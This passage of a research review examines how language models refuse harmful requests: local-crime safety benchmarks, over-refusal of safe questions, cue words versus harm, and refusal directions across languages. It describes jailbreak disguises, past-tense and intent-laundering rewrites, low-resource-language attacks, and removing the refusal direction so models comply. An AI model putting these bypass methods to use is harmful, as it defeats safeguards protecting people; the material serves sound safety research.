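Grok had the largest gap, at 4.3 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better on the local types. Each model answered about 2,250 attacks of each kind. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly three points for a model with a mid-range attack success rate, and only Grok's gap is clearly larger than that.

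Two features of the test may hide a bigger effect. Choi and colleagues point out that the shared requests also contain local banks, apps and laws, so the comparison measures the effect of a uniquely local crime, not of a local setting as a whole. The attacking model also kept revising each disguise until it worked on another model, so requests that were easier to refuse may have ended up with better disguises, which would tend to narrow the difference between the two groups.

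A model also needs little local knowledge to see that the original requests are harmful. The instructions for writing them called for openly malicious wording. In the *jeonse* example, the user plainly wants to steal tenants' money, which a model could recognise as theft even if it had never heard of *jeonse*. The disguise then hides the intent, for instance behind a supposed research project, but seeing through such a pretext is a general skill. *XL-SafetyBench* is therefore better at showing that models can refuse local crimes without much cultural knowledge than at ruling out the recognition explanation.

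That explanation is more plausible for harms whose meaning is purely local, such as a regional slur or a coded political symbol. In the long everyday requests, models detected 56.3% of the legal risks but only 31.5% of the symbolic taboos, such as unlucky numbers and colours. Choi and colleagues suggest that legal risks are easier to detect because more documents state the laws explicitly. A hateful message that relies on a local symbol could easily get past a model that would refuse an open insult. To test this, researchers would need pairs of requests with the same target and severity, one using a well-known insult and the other a local code word. They would also need to ask the model separately what the code word means.

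### Models that look safe because they don't engage

Some of the lowest ASRs belong to small models built for a single country. Choi and colleagues tested three such models in each country except the United States. CroissantLLM, a French–English model with 1.3 billion parameters, had an ASR of 8.0%, not far above Claude 4.6 Opus's. But 62.9% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent, and it scored 21.6% on the French version of the multiple-choice exam, where guessing would give 25%.

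The table shows the seven country-specific models with an ASR below 35%. The last column gives unsafe answers as a share of all answers except the irrelevant ones. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Country | Unsafe | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refused | Unsafe, leaving out irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0 | 62.9 | 29.1 | 22 |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6 | 54.4 | 28.0 | 39 |
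| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6 | 44.7 | 37.7 | 32 |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2 | 72.7 | 3.1 | 89 |
| SOLAR-100B | South Korea | 32.0 | 33.1 | 34.9 | 48 |
| Iberian-7B | Spain | 32.9 | 27.1 | 40.0 | 45 |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7 | 1.6 | 63.7 | 35 |

The two Indian models show how misleading the ASR can be. Param2 looks safer than Sarvam because its ASR is about ten points lower, but it refused only 3.1% of the attacks, while Sarvam refused 63.7%. When Param2 did engage with an attack, it nearly always gave an unsafe answer. The last column is only a rough guide and doesn't predict what Param2 would do if it understood every prompt, because a weak model may engage mainly with the simpler ones.

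Across all 27 models, the ASR and the share of irrelevant answers have a correlation of −0.81, partly because an answer can't count as both unsafe and irrelevant. A model with 60% irrelevant answers, for example, can't have an ASR above 40%. If every model refused exactly 20% of the attacks, the correlation would be −1 whatever the reasons for the irrelevant answers. The refusal rates in the table are better evidence, and in four of the seven models irrelevant answers outnumbered refusals.

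Execution errors don't explain the pattern. Such errors led the researchers to exclude 1.4% of the answers, including 100 of CroissantLLM's 450, mostly because the prompt was too long for the model. Counting every excluded answer as unsafe changes the correlation only slightly, to −0.79.

Non-engagement matters much less in the leading models, which almost never gave irrelevant answers to the attacks. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4.1 mini misunderstood about 0.3% of prompts in Javanese and none in the other languages they tested. A low ASR is therefore much more likely to reflect refusal in a leading model than in a small local model, whose ASR is hard to interpret without its refusal rate.

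### Does training on local text help?

Building a model for a country did not make it good at detecting that country's cultural problems. Most of the 27 local models detected fewer than 15% of them. The best, LG's K-EXAONE, detected 30% of the Korean problems, compared with an average of 59.8% for the ten leading models. Larger local models detected more, but those with over 50 billion parameters averaged only 13.8%.

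Larger local models gave fewer irrelevant answers but weren't reliably safer. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 60.5% for local models below 10 billion parameters and 63.5% for those above 50 billion. A.X-K1, a Korean model with 519 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on the multiple-choice exam in Korean, close to GPT-5.4's 84.6%, but its ASR on the Korean attacks was 90.0%, about twice GPT-5.4's 45.3%.

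These comparisons can't isolate the effect of local text, because the models also differ in size, budget and safety training. Ukarapol and colleagues ran a fairer test by comparing Thai and Southeast Asian models before and after further training on local text, and found no consistent change in safety. Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation would explain the mixed results if the extra text adds local knowledge but few examples of refusal.

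## Does refusal respond to alarming words or to the harm itself?

In English, refusal responds to both alarming words and the harm itself. Alarming words can make a model refuse a harmless request, but in the most direct test, a small model refused harmful requests just as often when they contained few such words. English is the best place to test the surface-cue explanation, because researchers can vary the wording without also changing the language, the country or the kind of crime. In local requests, several of these usually change together, so the English results apply only partly.

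### Safe questions that sound dangerous

Over-refusal has been a known problem since the first widely used chatbots. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. Meta's Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. The researchers attributed this to "lexical overfitting", meaning the model was too sensitive to certain words or phrases.

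Meta's standing instructions also contributed to the refusals. Without them, the same model fully refused only 14% of the safe questions, even though it had not been retrained and still had whatever links it had learned between words and refusal.

In *XSTest*, GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe questions (6.4%), and 13 of those 16 asked for private details about fictional characters. It refused all but one of the 200 unsafe questions, although many of them share most of their words with a safe question. GPT-4 evidently relied on more than single alarming words. But the unsafe questions all state the harm clearly, so *XSTest* does not show whether models refuse harmful requests that contain no alarming words.

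The same kind of mistake can affect people in distress. For *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%. Most of the other models nearly always engaged. These refusal rates include replies that only referred the person elsewhere.

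Goel and colleagues then weakened the refusal direction in the two models that refused most often. This reduced the refusals, even though they had computed the direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, with none about suicide. The models therefore seem to turn away some people in distress through the same mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests. But the replies did not become reliably safer when the models engaged more. The posts are also about a different subject from ordinary requests, so the study can't show which words, if any, set off the refusals.

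### Varying harm and wording separately

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested whether refusal needs alarming words, sorting existing English prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they contained such words. Kwon preregistered the experiment and fixed the word list and labels before looking at the results. All the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The harmless prompts with alarming words came from XSTest, and those without came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

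Each of the four groups had 120 prompts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The last column is the average score from a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to estimate how harmful the request is, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Request | Refused (%) | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100 | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without them | 100 | 0.982 |
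| Harmless, with alarming words | 59 | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without them | 8 | 0.035 |

Harmful requests had the same refusal rate with and without alarming words. Harmless requests had a refusal rate 51 points higher when they contained alarming words, even though their average harm score stayed low.

Kwon compared the two influences using a logistic regression, which in its standard form is

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ · harm + b₂ · alarming words

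where p is the probability of refusal. A larger weight means a stronger influence. The weight was 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for alarming words.

The weight of 5.12 for harm is inexact because it depends partly on how Kwon fitted the regression. The model refused every harmful prompt, so the data put no upper limit on this weight, and an unconstrained regression would keep raising it. We can trust that harm mattered more than wording, but not that it mattered 2.3 times as much.

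A refusal rate of 100% also leaves no room for alarming words to raise it. Kwon therefore repeated the experiment with SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model from Hugging Face that refuses only about 63% of plainly harmful requests. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of the harmful prompts without them, and only 12% of the harmless prompts with them. The regression weights were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for alarming words. If the regression coded each property as present or absent, harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 and alarming words by about 1.7.

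Kwon describes the seven-point difference among harmful prompts as small but real. If each group again had 120 prompts, the difference is about eight prompts, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 12 points in either direction. The result is therefore compatible with wording having no effect or an effect of nearly 20 points.

These results suggest that alarming words alone can make a model refuse a harmless request, but that models sometimes refuse harmful requests without them. A simple version of the surface-cue explanation, in which refusal depends only on a list of dangerous words, can't account for refusals that occur without such words.

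### What the experiment leaves open

The two groups of harmful prompts contain different requests from the same test set, so they may differ in topic or severity as well as in trigger words. Kwon describes the comparison as stripping trigger words from harmful prompts, but nobody edited the prompts.

The prompts may share other cues too. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that more than 45% of AdvBench prompts nearly duplicate another prompt in the set, and that some recurring phrases signal bad intent even though each word is ordinary. A prompt without any of Kwon's listed words could still contain such a phrase, or simply sound like a typical AdvBench request. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so developers may also have used it in safety training.

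The harm score doesn't settle this, because Kwon trained the classifier on AdvBench. The classifier gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.97 but XSTest's unsafe questions only 0.49, so it responds partly to the style of AdvBench, which both harmful groups share.

The comparison between harmless groups has a similar weakness, because XSTest questions differ from Alpaca instructions in more than their alarming words. Kwon therefore treats the measured effect of wording on harmless requests as an upper bound. Both models are also very small, and Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases.

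### Changing one word at a time

Editing the same prompt avoids most of these problems. *Which Words a Model Fears* reports tests on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, using ten answers to each prompt. The researchers took 130 harmful prompts that the models had answered at least some of the time and added one unrelated word associated with harm to the end of each. The refusal rate rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points.

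In Qwen3.5-4B, the rise appeared even when the model could reliably identify the added word as out of place in a separate chat, so it had the information it needed to disregard the word.

The researchers also replaced one word in each prompt with a synonym that had no association with harm. On harmless prompts that the models had refused, this lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word in the same way changed it by at most 2 points. On harmful prompts, the drop was 8 to 23 points.

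This last result is better evidence than Kwon's that wording affects whether models refuse harmful requests, because the rest of each prompt stayed the same. It also rules out the strongest reading of the asymmetry, that alarming words matter only for harmless requests. But the effect was partial, and the judged harmfulness of the answers rose by at most 4 points, much less than refusal fell. In many cases where the models stopped refusing, they must therefore have given answers that the judge did not consider harmful. A study that measures only refusal could overstate the danger of a change in wording.

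For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, the alarming word had no synonym that kept its meaning without the association with harm. In those prompts, the word is simply the name of the harm, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model responds to the word or to the harm, at least within English.

The eight models also differed in how strongly each word affected their internal refusal signal. When the researchers ranked words by this effect, the other models' rankings correlated with Qwen3.5-4B's at between 0.36 and 0.76. Rewriting a prompt for a local culture may therefore remove an important cue for one model but leave another model's cues in place. This could be one reason the same adapted prompts raise the attack success rate much more for some models than for others.

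### Cues that are not alarming at all

Words that aren't alarming can also trigger refusal. Xue and colleagues took the harmless parts of harmful training requests, including ordinary phrases about offices, documents or videos. A model trained only on harmful examples refused all of these phrases. It also refused 96% of the rewordings furthest from the training text.

Those two figures are weak evidence about the effect of particular phrases, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. Adding about 22,000 ordinary instructions to the training data did not always prevent this. In a separate comparison, a model trained with them refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, which hardly resemble harmful requests.

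Replacing the ordinary instructions with only 248 harmless requests based on the remainders, each paired with a helpful answer, gave a more useful result. Refusal of the maths problems fell to 1%, and the model still refused most harmful requests. However, across three test sets, the share of harmful requests that got past it rose from 0–1.4% to 2–8%.

The model could therefore learn to answer requests containing these ordinary phrases and still refuse more than 90% of harmful requests. This suggests that refusal doesn't depend on these harmless cues. But the test prompts still contained the harmful words, so the result doesn't show that the model would refuse without them.

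Grammar can also affect refusal. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that the leading models of the time often answered harmful requests when they were put in the past tense. Adding such requests to safety training largely fixed the problem in the model they retrained.

### How openly a request states the harm

Golchin and Wetter report the largest effect of rewording. When they rewrote the alarming cues in AdvBench requests, the average share of unsafe answers across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, rose from 3.9% to 87.5%. This seems at first to contradict Kwon's result on the same test set.

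However, the rewriting changed the setting of the requests as well as their words, so it can't show how much the words mattered. It was also meant to imply the harmful purpose, whereas Kwon's prompts without alarming words are still AdvBench requests, which usually state what the user wants to do. Such a request can openly ask for help with a crime without using any word on a list of alarming words.

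Refusal may therefore depend on how openly a request states the harm, rather than on alarming words or the harm itself. This would reconcile the two results, because models would refuse a plainly stated crime in almost any vocabulary but often miss one they had to infer. It would also fit *XL-SafetyBench*, where the original requests for local crimes were openly malicious and got through hardly more often than requests for shared ones.

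When a request describes *jeonse* fraud in the normal terms of the Korean property market, the model has to know how that market works to see who loses money. If it complies, the lack of alarming words may seem to be the reason, but the model may have failed to recognize the harm.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a way to tell these cases apart inside a model. They read the activations at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that the chat format adds.

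At each point, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the model's mistakes more closely resembled harmful instructions that it refused or harmless instructions that it answered. Harmful requests that the model had answered resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled answered requests at the end of the whole prompt. Harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern.

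The first position therefore seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse it. Zhao and colleagues computed a direction from each position, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. They report that in Llama 2 the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, on a measure where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

Low similarity between a harm direction and a refusal direction is, on its own, weak evidence that a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. Kwon also found a similarity of about 0.1 and at first took it to mean that refusal relied on a feature separate from harm. Kwon later withdrew that reading because over-refusal of harmless XSTest questions had distorted the refusal direction.

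Zhao and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the activations directly. They gave a model a request, such as one for help making a cake, and asked whether it could cause harm. The model was told to answer "Certainly" or "No", and it normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a blog post about the work, objected in the comments that "refusal" in this test only means answering "No", which is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words of refusal.

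That weakens half of the result, because if the refusal direction pushes a model towards "No", the answer about the cake would stay the same whatever happened to the model's judgement of harm. The other half is stronger. The harmfulness direction can make a model refuse ordinary requests, but here it produced "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal, so it must carry some information about harm that is separate from the tendency to refuse.

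### Can either signal fail alone?

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation in more models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are close together in the middle layers and move apart in the late ones, and the same structure appeared in five model families. Some ways of disguising a request weakened the refusal signal, some weakened the harm signal, and some weakened both. A harm signal that was missing at first could appear later, when the model was already writing a harmful answer.

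*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that harmful and harmless requests can be distinguished using the activations of 12 models, including some that had not yet had safety training and some whose ability to refuse had been removed after it. A model may therefore pick up information about harm from ordinary text and keep it even when it no longer refuses.

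This makes the connection explanation plausible, because a model can apparently represent a harm that safety training never linked to refusal. But the disguised requests show that it is just as possible for the harm signal to be missing, which would support the recognition explanation instead. These experiments show what can happen inside a model, but they don't establish what happens when it reads a local request.

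Classifiers trained on a model's activations can also mistake style for harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such classifiers on several open models. They were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they had learned from, but they recognised at most 44% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful sets as harmful, and sometimes almost none.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure. The classifiers correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers also rephrased the sentences, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had mostly learned how harmful requests in their training data were phrased.

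This means that a high "harm score" on a local request could come from its phrasing, and that unfamiliar phrasing could produce a low score even when the model represents the request as harmful. The models may still have a general representation of harm, since a classifier may rely on an easier cue even when a better one is available. Zhao and colleagues' test with the cake is less exposed to this problem because it changes the model's answer instead of only predicting a label. They also report that the harmfulness direction varies more between types of harm than the refusal direction does. A direction computed from English requests about hacking may therefore be a poor measure of whether a model represents a regional insult as harmful.

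### From familiar harms to local ones

The asymmetry in Kwon's experiment may not hold for local requests. Harmful AdvBench prompts without alarming words still describe harms that are common in English safety data. A local scenario can change the harm, the names and the words at once, and each change may have a larger effect when combined with the others.

A model might detect a familiar crime both by the alarming words in a request and by what the request asks for. Removing the words would then make little difference. If the crime were unfamiliar, the words might be the only cue, and the model could refuse much less often without them. An experiment that tested only familiar harms would not show this drop.

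To separate the possibilities, researchers could extend the comparison of *jeonse* fraud with American rental fraud. They would first write every request in English and vary three things independently:

- **The scheme:** an ordinary rental fraud, or one built on large *jeonse*-style deposits.
- **The names:** American or Korean people, places and institutions.
- **The wording:** openly criminal terms, or a neutral description of the same act.

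This gives eight versions of each request. Some would be unusual but understandable, such as one about an American landlord who takes a large refundable deposit in place of rent. The versions would need to be similarly severe, and the prompts would have to be new. The purpose would also need to be equally clear in both wordings. Otherwise, a difference in refusals could come from how openly the request states its purpose rather than from its vocabulary.

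The most informative result would be whether wording matters more for the local scheme than for the familiar one. With R as the refusal rate, this is

[R(local, alarming) − R(local, neutral)] − [R(familiar, alarming) − R(familiar, neutral)]

Suppose a model refuses 95% of the familiar requests with alarming words and 93% without them, but 90% and 60% of the local ones. Removing the alarming words lowers refusal by 2 points for familiar requests and 30 points for local ones, a difference of 28 points. Refusal would then depend very little on alarming words for familiar harms but heavily for local ones.

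Each version would also need a harmless counterpart with the same names and similar vocabulary, such as a tenant asking how to protect a deposit. Asking the model separately whether the scheme harms anyone would test the recognition explanation. If the model refused less often even where it answered that question correctly, the surface-cue and connection explanations would both remain possible. The model's activations could help distinguish them if the harmless counterparts did not produce the same harmfulness signal.

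The experiment would have to be much larger than Kwon's. Researchers would need about 750 separate prompts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 66% to 59%, or fewer if they compared closely matched versions of the same request. Repeating the test in Korean would then show whether the language adds to the effects of the scheme, the names and the wording.

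## Do models use the same refusal mechanism in every language?

Models largely use the same refusal mechanism across languages, at least in those where they already refuse reliably. When researchers removed one feature computed from English prompts, open models mostly stopped refusing in other languages too. But the same models complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba even before the feature was removed. A shared mechanism does not make all languages equally safe, because the signal that triggers it can be too weak. Nearly all of this evidence comes from translated English prompts, which limits what it shows about requests set in another culture.

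### How researchers find a refusal direction

Researchers compute the refusal direction at one layer of a model by subtracting one average activation from another:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

We can picture r as an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the activations average (5, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, 0) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 3), which has a length of 5. Dividing r by its length gives r̂ = (0.8, 0.6), an arrow of length 1 in the same direction.

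Every prompt has a score along this direction, written x · r̂. A prompt with activation (6, 2) scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6. The average harmful prompt scores 5.8 and the average harmless one 0.8.

A difference between two averages may have no influence on the answer. To test for cause, researchers remove the direction from the activations while the model is running:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

In the example, (6, 2) becomes (6, 2) − 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, −1.6), which has a score of zero. The rest of the activation stays the same. If the model now answers requests it used to refuse, its refusals must have depended on the removed part.

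Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to calculate a candidate direction at every layer and at several positions near the end of the prompt, then kept the one that worked best on separate prompts. Removing this direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

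The name "refusal direction" is slightly misleading because the formula compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, not refused prompts with answered ones. The result can therefore mix a model's representation of harm with its tendency to refuse, which Zhao and colleagues found to be partly separate. Some researchers call it a harmfulness direction.

### More than one direction

Later work found that refusal depends on more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation procedure to search for directions that suppress refusal when removed and cause it when added. They found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all directions made by adding positive amounts of a few basic directions.

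Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions whose scores stay the same when one of the others is removed, and found several. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, removing four or more of these together suppressed refusal more than removing the original difference between averages did.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, but steering a model with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Two languages could likewise have different refusal directions and still share most of the mechanism. Comparing their directions therefore gives weaker evidence about whether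 they share a mechanism than removing one language's direction and testing refusal in the other.

### One direction in fourteen languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports results of that test in 14 languages. The researchers translated English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, has 572 harmful test prompts per language. The researchers translated the answers back into English before a judge model classified them.

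Removing the refusal direction computed from English prompts raised compliance in every language, in models from four families. Removing one computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages where the models had refused reliably.

General damage to the model does not explain the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the English direction cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2%, but its score on a multiple-choice exam fell only from 68.5% to 68.0%. The researchers also removed each of two other differences between averages, taken from other points in the model. The refusal rate was 100% in one case and 55% in the other.

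Yoruba was the exception among the 14 languages. Before any intervention, Gemma-2-9B complied with 56.6% of the harmful Yoruba prompts, Qwen2.5-7B with 74.0% and Llama-3.1-8B with 82.9%. Gemma complied with no more than 7.9% in any other language. Removing the English direction still raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance to 28%. Gemma's remaining refusals in Yoruba therefore seem to rely largely on the same direction as its English ones.

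### How a shared mechanism can fail

The PolyRefuse study concludes that refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages, but that models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. Harmful prompts that the models answered had activations between those of refused prompts and those of harmless ones.

A shared mechanism can fail in ways other than poor separation. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's score along the refusal direction is above 4. The table shows invented scores for three languages that share this direction and threshold.

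| Language | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 to 7 | 0 to 2 | The model refuses all the harmful prompts and answers all the harmless ones |
| Language with lower scores | 2 to 3.5 | −2 to 0 | The model answers everything |
| Language with overlapping scores | 1 to 5 | 0 to 4 | The model refuses only some of the harmful prompts |

In the second language, every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, but no score reaches the threshold. Adding 3 to every score would fix this, since harmful prompts would then score 5 to 6.5 and harmless ones 1 to 3. In the third language, no such shift would work, because some harmful prompts score lower than some harmless ones.

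The separation scores in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* do not fit the overlap account well. The researchers measured separation with the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. English had the highest score in all three models, as the account predicts. But in Llama, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 versus 0.22), although the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Yoruba also scored higher than German in Qwen. The researchers suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even when the group is not far from the harmless prompts.

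### Lower scores or overlapping ones?

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that lower scores are the more common problem. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

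Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. They then calculated the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which would be 50% if the scores were uninformative. This chance was above 85% in most languages, including some in which the models rarely refused. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, and the researchers had to add more of the direction to bring refusal in those languages to its peak.

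But adding the direction did not always restore refusal. In one experiment, the researchers used a small classifier to detect harmful prompts from the activations, and added a fixed amount of the direction when it flagged one. In Gemma, only 0.6% of the harmful low-resource prompts received this boost and still got an answer, compared with 25.3% in Qwen and 26.2% in Llama. A weak signal therefore explains Gemma's failures well but leaves many of Qwen's and Llama's unexplained, unless those two models needed a larger boost.

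The Yoruba results also show that refusing harmful prompts doesn't prove a model's refusal mechanism works. Qwen refused 43.5% of the harmful Yoruba prompts but also 39.8% of the harmless ones, so its refusals hardly depended on whether a prompt was harmful. The measured rates also depend on the judge that labels the answers. Gemma complied with 56.6% of the harmful Yoruba prompts in the original study, but Aziz and colleagues' judge counted only 33.4% of its answers to the same prompts as non-refusals. When people checked 600 of that judge's labels, most of the errors they found were answers wrongly labelled as refusals.

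### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik, and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts the model complied with after Ivanova removed a direction computed from each language.

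| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The English and Belarusian directions transferred well to most of the other languages. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English (6% compliance), and the Tajik direction had a limited effect on it (33%).

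The high figures for Bashkir and Tajik prompts are harder to interpret, because the model already complied with most of them. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the possible rise each removal produced:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Removing the English direction raised compliance with Tajik prompts from 0.920 to 0.991, so Δ is 0.071 / 0.080, or about 0.89. Removing the Tajik direction did not change compliance with these prompts, so Δ is zero. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more Bashkir prompts.

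Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusal in any language tested. The table doesn't fully support this for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction nearly tripled compliance with Belarusian prompts, from 24.7% to 71.9% (Δ ≈ 0.63). The 95% confidence interval for the higher figure is 68.2% to 75.5%, so chance does not plausibly explain the increase. The Tajik direction seems to capture part of the shared mechanism.

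A bad estimate of a shared refusal direction would also transfer poorly, so the poor transfer from Bashkir doesn't show that Bashkir has its own refusal mechanism. If c is the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true direction (1 if they are the same, 0 if unrelated), removing the estimate multiplies the refusal signal at that point by about 1 − c². That leaves 19% of the signal at a similarity of 0.9 and 91% at 0.3. At the layer that Ivanova used, the Bashkir and English directions had a similarity of about −0.01, so removing the Bashkir direction should have little effect on refusal in English, and that is what happened.

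The refusal directions for Bashkir and Tajik were also hard to estimate well, because the model refused only about 12% of the harmful Bashkir prompts and 8% of the Tajik ones. Ivanova took the Bashkir direction from layer 30, the best layer for English, although the Bashkir and English directions were most similar in layers 35 to 40.

The English direction gives clearer evidence that the mechanism is shared. Removing this direction eliminated most of the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding it reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and to 1% in Belarusian.

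These results come from one model, and Google's software translated the prompts. Ivanova is not a native speaker of the three target languages, so checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and considers the Bashkir check the least reliable. Garbled translations could therefore explain some of the low refusal rates.

### When the harm signal itself is missing

PolyRefuse takes its harmful prompts from safety tests and its harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions, so a direction computed from them could partly reflect differences in style or topic. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) matched the prompts more closely by taking 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench and replacing only the harmful phrase in each to make a harmless counterpart. They then translated the pairs into 17 other languages and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B,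 a multilingual model from Cohere.

With plain translation, Llama's attack success rate rose from about 8% in high-resource languages to more than 70% in the lower-resource groups, and reached 100% in Yoruba. An answer counted as a success if it wasn't a refusal, was long enough and was in a suitable language, so these figures may include confused replies.

Ifebi and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations in each language. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the classifiers usually separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, even where the model often complied. The researchers conclude that the harm signal was present but too weak to trigger refusal, much like the second language in the invented example. But in Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than chance in the later layers, where the harm signal itself seemed to be missing.

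This conflicts with Aziz and colleagues, who could detect harm in all six of their low-resource languages, including Yoruba. The choice of harmless prompts may explain part of the difference. A Yoruba request for help with a crime differs in many ways from a Yoruba cooking question, but it differs from its matched harmless counterpart by only one phrase. A model that understands Yoruba poorly could represent the topic of a request without representing that the request is harmful. The two studies also read the activations at different layers, which may contribute to the difference.

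Ifebi and colleagues also looked for five separate refusal directions in each model. Only the first separated harmful from harmless prompts well across many languages. In Qwen, the average gap between the two groups along this direction was 9.7 in English and 5.3 in other languages. Along the other four directions, the gap outside English was close to zero or reversed. English refusal may therefore have several parts, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and other languages may share mainly one of them. But for this comparison, Ifebi and colleagues analysed only stored activations and did not test whether removing the directions changed refusal.

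### Shared detection, separate refusal

Languages could also share a refusal mechanism at one stage and differ at a later one. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an Indian model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They used 100 harmful prompts, each matched with a harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

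In a middle layer, the harm directions were nearly the same in all six languages. Their cosine similarity was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. But the harm signal was weaker outside English. The distance between the average harmful and harmless activations was 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the other languages.

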